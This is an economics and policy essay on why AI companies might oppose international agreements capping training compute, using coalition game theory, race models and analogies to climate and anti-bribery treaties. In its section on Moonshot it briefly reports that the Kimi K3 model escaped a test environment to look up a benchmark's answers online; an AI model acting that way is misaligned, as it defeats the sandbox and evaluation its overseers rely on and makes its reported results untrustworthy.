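# Free riding on international AI agreements: why companies oppose joining and how that weakens support at home

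## The claim, and what free riding on a treaty means

Under international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), states would jointly limit how the technology develops. The most far-reaching proposals would either cap the computing power a company may use to train an AI model, or halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. States that join an agreement are parties, and together they form a coalition. Other states are non-parties. Because no higher authority can compel a state to join, every proposal has to account for non-parties and the companies based in them, which could keep building what the coalition forbids. A free rider is a state or company that gains from the restraint of others without restraining itself.

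Free riders could defeat an agreement by building superintelligence themselves. They could also defeat it earlier, because companies that would have to obey the rules object that rivals abroad would not, and press their own governments to stay out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, raised this second problem in 2025 as a difficulty for its own treaty proposal.

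### The agreement at issue

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty on behalf of MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first seats on its governing council, and other states would join later.

The main rules concern training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure its scale in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model. Any cluster of chips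 with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors may operate only in a monitored facility. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own it.

This is a low cap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵. A company inside the coalition could keep selling its existing models but could not train successors at a similar scale. It also could not count on better training algorithms to make up the difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so their draft restricts research into such algorithms too. These limits all add to the compliance cost, which is what a company loses by obeying the agreement, including the products it may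 not build. Scher and colleagues list costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their plan, along with the loss of the American lead.

They also acknowledge that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement," and judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing it. MIRI responds that political will often appears only after an alarming accident or a swing in public opinion, and proposes starting with smaller steps such as joint declarations and domestic tracking of chips. The argument about companies is therefore a prediction about a treaty that does not yet exist.

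### Two groups of companies, three links

The forecast appears in *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, a post that MIRI's team published on 25 November 2025. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

Companies in states that join an agreement carry a compliance cost that their rivals in states outside it do not. Those rivals can win customers with lower prices or with stronger products that the rules forbid. Companies that expect to lose business this way have a reason to lobby their governments against joining. MIRI describes these companies as already being in party states, but they can lobby against joining only before their government joins. After that, they can press it to leave or to loosen the rules.

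Companies in non-party states have another motive. They stand to make enormous profits by pushing close to superintelligence, yet they are "not on the hook for the damage" if it escapes control and kills everyone. Economists call harm that falls on others a negative externality. The hazard externality here is the part of the catastrophe risk that a developer creates but leaves out of its own calculation. These companies also lobby, but they lobby their own governments to stay free of the treaty's limits.

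The third link is that reluctance could spread back to the first group. MIRI says it "could be contagious" because more responsible companies in states that might join will be wary of competing against outsiders with so little to lose. Such a company may believe the warnings about superintelligence and still not want its government to sign.

A company inside the coalition complains about unequal treatment, and much of its complaint would disappear if every competitor's government joined. A company outside the coalition is better off with a treaty that binds only its rivals than with no treaty, so it would oppose universal membership. An assurance that "everyone will have to comply" might therefore win over companies inside the coalition but alarm those outside it.

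MIRI offers no evidence for any of the links, which take up three short paragraphs in a longer list of problems that non-parties could cause. Several other items on the list also affect the decision to join. Researchers may move abroad, taking scarce expertise with them, and parties may secretly place forbidden work in unmonitored countries. Parties must also pay to monitor non-parties. Early on, there are many countries to monitor and few parties to share the cost, so a small country benefits from waiting to join. Such a country is a free rider in the oldest sense, and economists have studied this behaviour for decades.

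### Why large treaties are hard to hold together

Most of that study concerns pollution. A stable climate is a public good, which means every country benefits from it whether or not it helped to protect it. Each country would therefore like the others to do the work, and no world government exists to make it do its share. States still sign treaties. By 1991 they had signed more than 140 on the environment, according to a chapter published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. How much such treaties change is a harder question.

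Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such agreements, so they have to be self-enforcing. Economists split this into two conditions. Internal stability means that no member would do better by leaving, and external stability means that no non-member would do better by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, which face much the same difficulty because a firm outside the cartel enjoys the high price without cutting its own output.

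The standard example shows how strict the two conditions are. Suppose there are n identical countries. Each gains b from every unit of pollution cut anywhere in the world, and cutting q units costs a country (c/2)q². A country acting alone cuts until the cost of the next unit equals its own benefit, b, so q = b/c. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all its members, so each member cuts k times as much, kb/c.

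Now take a country deciding whether to be the k-th member, and measure everything in units of b²/c. If it stays out, it saves the difference between a member's cost and an outsider's, k²/2 − 1/2. It also loses something. Its own cuts are smaller by k − 1, and each of the other k − 1 members, now in a smaller coalition, cuts one unit less, so the world loses 2(k − 1) units of abatement. Joining pays only if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

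2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2, which rearranges to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side factors into (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition holds only for k between 1 and 3. The condition does not contain n, so at most three countries join whether the world has ten countries or two hundred.

With ten countries and b = c = 1, the figures are these:

| Members | Total pollution cut | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
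|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A country considering becoming the fourth member would get a payoff of 14 inside the treaty but already gets 15.5 outside, so it stays out. Full cooperation would give every country 50, five times what each gets with no agreement. But a country that leaves the full coalition gets 81.5 if the other nine keep cooperating. Under the stable treaty of three, the countries cut 16 units out of a possible 100, compared with 10 under no treaty.

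Carraro and Siniscalco, in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, likewise found that stable coalitions exist but that only a small number of countries join them. Later work showed that larger coalitions can be stable under some conditions. In the version that Carraro and Siniscalco published in 1993, payments from members to newcomers enlarge the coalition, and can even bring in every country, but only if the members can commit themselves in some way. The result also depends on how the remaining members respond when one leaves. The calculation above assumes that they reduce their efforts but continue to cooperate. Another branch of the literature, which Grabisch and colleagues review, assumes that one departure ends the whole agreement. Leaving is then no longer attractive, so a treaty of all countries can hold. Grabisch and colleagues' own model includes a charge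 for leaving, which can also make larger coalitions stable.

### Where superintelligence differs from pollution

The three-country result may be less damaging to the case for a global halt to AI development than it looks, partly because few states can train frontier models. If only two or three could ever do so, a stable coalition of two or three could include them all. But more states are becoming able to. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next in line would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere.

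Contributions to an AI treaty also combine differently from contributions to a climate treaty. Cuts in pollution add up, so in the table nine countries still achieve 82 units out of 100 when the tenth shirks. With superintelligence, one reckless project outside the coalition is enough to "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states", according to MIRI. Economists call this kind of good a weakest-link good because its level depends on whoever contributes least. Each holdout with enough chips matters far more than a holdout from a climate treaty, so the MIRI draft has the coalition reward outsiders for joining and penalize them for staying away.

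Free riding on an AI treaty can destroy the benefit the free rider hopes to keep. A country that burns coal while others cut back still enjoys most of the better climate, but a country that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence while others hold back dies with them. To profit from staying outside, a company has to sell products stronger than the coalition allows without crossing the danger threshold, the level of capability beyond which humans could lose control. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, so a company can't tell at the start whether its course will be profitable or fatal.

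A state that takes the danger seriously therefore has a reason of its own to hold back, which the coal-burning country lacks. The strength of that reason depends on what the state believes about the risk.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that any arms control would be extremely unstable if the AI race is tight, because the temptation to rush to build superintelligence, and the fear that others will, are too great. He added that climate treaties had hardly gone well, even though they address a much easier problem. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage at length.

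This describes a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The competing description is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other won't. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both stable, and the obstacle to cooperation is each player's doubt that the other will cooperate.

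Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (reading their table in the order their text requires). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is above one in nine. They therefore conclude that treaty inspections need not be perfect, only good enough to keep that confidence above a critical level. The figures are invented, and a smaller gap between the payoffs of 10 and 2 would require much more confidence.

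*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a rule for whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, D the size of the loss if control fails, and p the probability that it fails. If neither state builds the AI, both get zero. If one stops, the other can expect (1 − p)W − pD from racing on alone. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when this falls below zero, which happens once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 per cent if D equals W, 10 per cent if D is nine times W, and 1 per cent if D is 99 times W.

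One reader commented on the essay that the benefit of victory might match or exceed the harm of disaster, particularly for an ageing leader who hopes superintelligence will bring a much longer life. Accepting this objection would move the switching point, possibly a long way, but would not change the algebra.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar rule in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries racing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If either hurries, both lose c. A careful country beats a hasty one with probability x, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and in a stag hunt, a kind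 of coordination game, when it is smaller. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, a country gains 2 by hurrying while the other is careful, before subtracting the shared loss, so mutual caution is stable when that loss is above 2.

Mutual haste is also stable, however large c becomes. Once one country is hurrying, the other incurs c whatever it does, and hurrying too at least restores an even chance of coming first. Tan (2025) builds his argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* on this point. He argues that the RAND game describes the time before a race begins. Once a race is under way, he argues, each side faces the catastrophe whether it moves or waits, so the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison and deters neither side. His model makes the strong assumption that the runner-up is left with almost nothing.

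Differences of belief make matters worse, because one unconvinced state with the means to build is enough to undo the bargain. Suppose that disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and that one government puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 5. Under the essay's rule, the second government is below the switching point and races whatever the first does. The first would gladly stop if the second did, but because the second will not, the first races too.

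Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a sufficiently worried state could pause even if its rival races. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.) In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their formulas give two thresholds for equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race where a small lead matters a lot. If the states consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, which the paper calls "safe harmony". If one state is well ahead, "subversion" is also possible, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard takes advantage by racing. This laggard comes closest to the free rider in MIRI's argument.

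The harmony depends on how the model defines a pause. A state that "pauses" is proceeding with perfect care and may still win, with a chance of about 18 per cent against an evenly matched racer. If it really halted, that chance would be zero, and racing back would be the better reply however bad a catastrophe would be, because the rival's 15 per cent risk is there either way. So it makes sense for a state to hold back unprompted when doing so lowers the danger. This is plausible for a state far in the lead, whose own laboratories are for the moment the main source of risk. It is much less plausible for one of several evenly matched states, and in that case the treaty needs some leverage over states that stay out.

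Roussel and colleagues think states see losing control of AI as more harmful than they used to. They cite polls, including a 2023 survey in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since that year. This evidence suggests concern, but it does not show that any government considers losing control several times worse than losing the race. Roussel and colleagues also say that competition still dominates.

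All these games treat a country as a single decision-maker, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation of their own. But governments decide under pressure from groups whose stakes differ from the nation's. Under the essay's rule, for example, a nation that thinks disaster nine times as bad as victory is good would want to stop once the risk of disaster passed 10 per cent. A company that expected the whole prize but counted only a tenth of the loss would not want to stop until the risk passed 53 per cent.

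## How cheaper, less careful rivals turn companies against joining

MIRI's argument begins with undercutting, in which companies not bound by a treaty win customers from those that are. How hard a company will lobby against joining depends on how much profit it expects to lose this way and how much of that loss would disappear if its rivals were bound too.

### Two companies, two markets

Economists often study this with a model of quantity competition. Each company decides how much to sell, taking its rival's sales as given, and the price settles where customers buy everything on offer. Suppose two companies from different countries sell the same AI service in both countries, and the two markets are the same size. In each market, the customer willing to pay the most would pay 12 more than a unit costs to supply, and the price drops by 1 with every unit sold. A company that sells q units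 while its rival sells r earns (12 − q − r)q in that market, which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. If both companies choose their quantities this way, each sells 4 units and earns 16 per market, or 32 in total.

Now suppose one company's country joins a treaty, and obeying it costs that company 1.5 per unit. The company's formula becomes q = (10.5 − r)/2, while its rival's stays the same.

| Who joins | Units per market (company, rival) | Price above original unit cost | Company's profit | Rival's profit |
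|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 4, 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Company's country only | 3, 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 40.5 |
| Both countries | 3.5, 3.5 | 5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

When only its own country joins, the company loses 14. The price rises by only a third of the compliance cost, because the rival sells more when the company sells less. When both countries join, the price rises by two-thirds of the cost and the company loses 7.5.

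If every country joined, the company would therefore recover 6.5 of the 14 it loses. It would still lose 7.5 from the rule itself, so it has reason to oppose even a treaty that every country has signed. Undercutting explains a little under half of its opposition. The rival gains 8.5 if it stays unbound while the company complies, and would lose 16 if its own country then joined.

These results depend on a compliance cost that grows with sales. Suppose the treaty instead required a yearly safety report costing 2, however much the company sold. The company's most profitable sales quantity would not change, so no customers would switch to its rival, and it would lose 2 whether or not the rival also had to report. A fixed cost can still drive a small company out of business, but it gives a large one little reason to fear being undercut.

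### What compliance costs

Testing, audits and reporting are mostly fixed costs of this kind, since a developer pays them per model or per year. For a frontier developer, the published estimates are small. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to developers of the most capable models. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimates that complying with it would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. AEI is a free-market think tank that tends to be wary of new regulation. The figures came from asking leading language models to read the Act and estimate the work.

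At $200 an hour, the upper figure is about $560,000. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to California's similar law, reports expert estimates that a training run big enough to fall under that law costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. A year of compliance would then cost less than 1 per cent of one run. Compliance estimates are shaky. In AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, two language models put first-year compliance with a Californian rule on risk assessments at 400 to 580 hours, against an official estimate of 120. Even if the New York figure were five times too low, the cost would still be around 4 per cent of a training run.

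Estimates for the European Union's AI Act look more alarming. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites costs of up to €400,000 for some systems and an increase of up to 17 per cent in development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17 per cent figure and traces it to a 2021 estimate, made three years before the Act became law. Both costs mainly burden small developers. €400,000 is 17 per cent of the cost of a project of about €2.4 million, but a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. Many large companies also do some of this work already. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated voluntary plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*.

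Companies still argue against even light rules on competitive grounds. OpenAI has warned of "regulatory arbitrage", in which development moves to the countries with the least oversight, and has said that even modest requirements could harm national security by slowing progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats this argument as part of a mistaken belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay competitive. The cost estimates support the paper as far as paperwork goes. The companies have a better argument about delay, because rivals catch up while a company spends a month waiting for a test result.

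A compute cap costs far more, because it forbids the next model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. It also cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. That total is around a million times the highest European estimate for a single system, though a cap would cost the company less than the full amount, since the chips could go on running existing models.

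A company that stopped improving its models would not keep its lead for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. He took the score of each leading open-weight model and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If American companies froze their public models and Moonshot kept its pace, customers could download an equivalent within about three months. By the same measure, a rule that delayed every American release by a month would cut the lead over Moonshot by about a third.

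The two-company model can also represent a cap. Suppose the next AI model is worth 6 more per unit to every customer and costs no more to run. Ignoring training costs, each company earns 72 if both release it. If only one company's country adopts the cap, that company keeps selling its old model and earns 8, while its rival earns 128. If both countries adopt the cap, each company earns 32, as before. The cap therefore costs a company 64 if it alone is bound, and binding the rival too would restore only 24 of that. Compared with the smaller rule, the cap exposes the company to a much larger loss from undercutting, but also to a much larger loss that would remain even if every country joined.

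### Cheap models from China

Customers can already choose cheaper models, and most of the strong ones are Chinese. In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3, $4.40 from Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to Fortune figures cited in *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). DeepSeek has since raised its prices. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much.

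Many customers have switched for at least part of their work. Mozilla reports that seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter's customers are mostly AI start-ups and technology companies, so usage in the wider economy may differ. But according to 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), the Wall Street Journal found that businesses in general were handing some tasks to cheap Chinese models because they had realised that most tasks do not always need the best model.

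American companies have lowered their prices too. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Woolf (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* and notes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the old price. Anthropic dropped a planned price rise soon afterwards. Liu (2026) links both decisions to Chinese competition in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also competing with each other. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that they released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September.

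The Chinese companies can have this effect without capturing many customers. Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". An American company can lose profit even if its customers only threaten to use a rival's product.

List prices sometimes exaggerate how much cheaper rivals' models are. *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that Moonshot's model cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmarking firm's test of office work, and took nearly an hour per task. But its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $2.11 per task on the firm's main index. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, calculated that this was 2.8 times cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5, though Kimi was slower and wordier. The capability gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt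 its index in October so that most of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12.

The price war shows that customers will switch to a cheaper model that is good enough, but not that lax rules made the model cheap. Chinese companies already undercut American ones with no treaty limiting either side, and Liu points to more efficient training. There is a little evidence that caution itself loses customers. The Wall Street Journal reports that some Claude users were unhappy with the safety limits Anthropic placed on Fable 5 in June, but does not say how many left because of them.

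A treaty might also bind the companies that are undercutting American ones today. In MIRI's draft, China is a founding member of the coalition, and Moonshot and DeepSeek would face the same cap as OpenAI. The remaining rivals would be in countries that now have weaker developers and fewer chips. MIRI argues that if the coalition controls the supply of chips, outsiders could not run even existing high-end models at competitive cost. Chinese price competition gives American companies a good reason to oppose a treaty without China, but that reason is much weaker if China joins.

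Open weights weaken that reassurance a little, because a model that has already spread cannot be recalled. American companies host such models themselves. One of these companies, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A ban on importing AI services would not reach copies already running on American servers, but those copies would stop improving once their makers had to obey the cap.

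### Distillation, and a rival that held back

Part of the Chinese price advantage may come from American research. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, and gain some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for all the work behind them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

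Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The answer affects how much a company has to fear from joining. If rivals advance mostly by copying, a freeze on American models would soon slow them too, so Moonshot might catch up in three months but would not then pull far ahead. If they advance mostly by their own efforts, a frozen American company would keep falling behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some support to the second view. Its launch announcement attributes its gains over K3 to much more reinforcement learning, a form of further training that rewards successful attempts,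 in hundreds of fields. That does not rule out distillation, but it shows that Moonshot is spending heavily on its own training.

The same model casts doubt on the assumption that unbound rivals will be less careful. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 per cent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent. Moonshot therefore gave up a lead over a Chinese competitor on this test without a treaty requiring it to.

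Moonshot gave up little that most customers pay for. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. It was also far better at hacking than Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test. Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A company not bound by an agreement may therefore accept a narrow limit that loses it few sales, but declining to train its next model would be a much larger sacrifice.

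### What carbon prices did to trade

Industries facing a carbon price have made the undercutting argument for decades, and economists have checked it against trade data. Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad that a climate policy causes, as a share of the fall at home. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, pooled 25 modelling studies. Without any protection at the border, the studies typically forecast leakage of 5 to 25 per cent. The average was 14 per cent, meaning that emissions would rise by 14 tonnes abroad for every 100 tonnes cut at home.

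Observed effects have usually been smaller. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined trade flows under the European carbon market and found no evidence of leakage. But Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found some leakage, with countries that took on emission targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol importing about 8 per cent more carbon embodied in goods from countries without targets.

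Economists have also studied whether strict pollution rules create "pollution havens" by driving dirty industries to laxer countries. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986. They estimated that in the 20 industries hit hardest by regulation, rising regulatory costs increased net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the growth in trade. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that the harm is real but small, and falls mainly on industries that use a lot of energy.

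Industry won large concessions even though the effects were small. The European Union gave free emission permits to industries it considered at risk of moving abroad. *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2014) drew on interviews with managers at 761 companies and found that the scheme substantially overcompensated companies. A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty would face the same difficulty, since companies know more than it does about how many customers they would lose and have good reason to exaggerate.

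Undercutting is easier in AI than in cement or steel. A cement kiln cannot move and cement is expensive to ship, but a software developer can often switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. The environmental policies that economists measured also raised costs only modestly, and none stopped steelmakers from improving their steel. Evidence from those policies is therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of testing and reporting rules, but a poor guide to the effects of a compute cap.

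### When companies try to bind their rivals

A company already under a rule can also respond to undercutting by asking for the rule to cover everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of this known as the Brussels effect, after the way European rules spread. A global company that faces many sets of rules complies with the strictest and then lobbies other governments to adopt it. Because it has already paid to comply, it gains if competitors must pay too.

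American companies did something similar over bribery. In the mid-1970s, more than 400 of them admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling more than $300 million, mostly to foreign officials and politicians. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. For two decades, very few other countries followed. Germany and France even let companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income.

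The companies complained almost immediately that they were being undercut. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed large companies for a 1981 report. More than 30 per cent of respondents with foreign business said the Act had cost them sales. Hines (1995) found in *Forbidden Payment* that American business activity in countries where bribery was common fell sharply after 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies without doing much to reduce bribery.

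Business groups first tried to loosen the Act. They partly succeeded in 1988, when Congress narrowed when a company was liable for bribes paid by its agents and added new defences. The same legislation instructed the president to seek an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Repeal was hardly possible because few politicians wanted to vote for legal bribery, so more companies sought similar rules for their competitors. Fritz Heimann, a lawyer at General Electric, helped found the campaign group Transparency International in 1993. In December 1997, 33 countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which committed them to laws similar to the Act. When President Clinton signed the legislation implementing the convention, he said that the uneven rules had been costing American companies an estimated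 $30 billion a year in lost contracts.

The complaint continued after the convention because members enforced the convention unequally. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law, saying it put American companies at a disadvantage. Companies that fear being undercut will care both whether a rival's government has signed an agreement and whether it punishes cheating.

In the two-company example, a company that alone bears the cost of 1.5 per unit earns 18. Repeal would add 14 to its profit, and binding its rival would add 6.5. If the two campaigns cost the same, the company should try to bind its rival only if that is more than twice as likely to succeed as repeal. After 1977 the odds favoured a treaty, since repeal was nearly hopeless and most of the rivals were in countries allied to the United States. But a company whose government has not yet joined can still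 keep its profit of 32, which is more than it would earn under any treaty in the first example.

The order of events therefore matters. Laws in California, New York and Europe already bind some AI companies and not others, so the companies they bind have a reason to want similar testing and reporting rules elsewhere. No comparable law caps training compute, so a company asked to support a cap is still choosing between a cap and no limit. If its lead lasts about three months, it also cannot count on having the twenty years that the American exporters had to bring their rivals under the same rule.

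The cost of training could change this. Suppose each company in the earlier example has to spend 50 to train the forbidden model. With no treaty, both will train it, because a company that declined would earn 8 instead of 22. If both countries adopted the cap, each company would save the 50 and earn 32. The companies would then want a cap on both of them, and would oppose their own country joining alone only because the rival could undercut them. With these figures, this happens whenever training costs between 40 and 64. Below 40, the companies earn more by racing than under any cap. Above 64, a company would rather fall behind than match its rival's new model.

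Whether AI companies are in that middle range depends on how much of their spending on compute future models will earn back. They and their investors have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on a forecast of that amount. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower development, but *Who Can Say No?* reports that he thinks democracies can slow down only so far while they feel a need to stay ahead of China, and that he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

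## Why companies outside an agreement take larger risks

MIRI argues that companies outside an agreement will keep pushing towards the danger threshold long after they should have stopped, because most of the damage would fall on other people.

### The break-even risk

Suppose the next step brings a company a gain of G if it goes well and a loss of L if it ends in catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is p. As for a state deciding whether to race, the step pays on average if

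p < G/(G + L).

But a company puts different numbers into the formula, since it cannot lose more than it is worth. Take a company worth $1 trillion that would gain $500 billion from its next model if it went well. It breaks even at a risk of 500/1,500, or 33 per cent. Suppose the same model would bring the world $10 trillion if it went well and do $1,000 trillion of damage if it did not. The world breaks even at 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. At any risk between 1 and 33 per cent, the company gains on average by going ahead, while the world loses. At 10 per cent, the company's expected gain is $350 billion and the world's expected loss is $91 trillion.

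These figures are invented, but the gap remains even when they change a lot. If the model brought the world $100 trillion, the world's limit would rise only to 9 per cent.

A developer also takes many steps, and the risks add up even though success makes a company more careful by giving it more to lose. Suppose that a company starts out worth $1 trillion, and that each step adds $500 billion to its value and carries a 10 per cent risk. The company stops after seven steps, when it is worth $4.5 trillion, because the eighth would only break even. Its chance of surviving all seven is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. Shareholders still gain on average, since a 48 per cent chance of $4.5 trillion is worth about twice the original $1 trillion. But everyone else has been exposed to a 52 per cent risk without being asked.

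### Why liability does not close the gap

The usual remedy for harm to others is to make whoever causes it pay, but a court cannot collect more than that party owns. A person or company is judgment-proof if its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The judgment proof problem* (1986). Shavell (2005) notes that such parties engage in risky activities too often and lack the incentive to take enough care.

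They also have little reason to buy insurance. In an example from the 1986 paper, someone who can pay only $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If this person insured the full amount, seven-tenths of the premium would cover harm they would never have paid for. Many people in that position will insure for less than the harm they might cause, or not at all.

The trillion-dollar company above could pay for a thousandth of a $1,000 trillion catastrophe. Making it liable for the full amount would not change its 33 per cent limit, because L already includes everything it owns. Liability does discourage smaller accidents when the company can pay for the damage. If a faulty model did $200 billion of damage to other people, a company worth $1 trillion could pay in full, so it would have a strong reason to prevent the accident. A start-up worth $5 billion would have less reason to prevent it, because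 it could lose no more than $5 billion.

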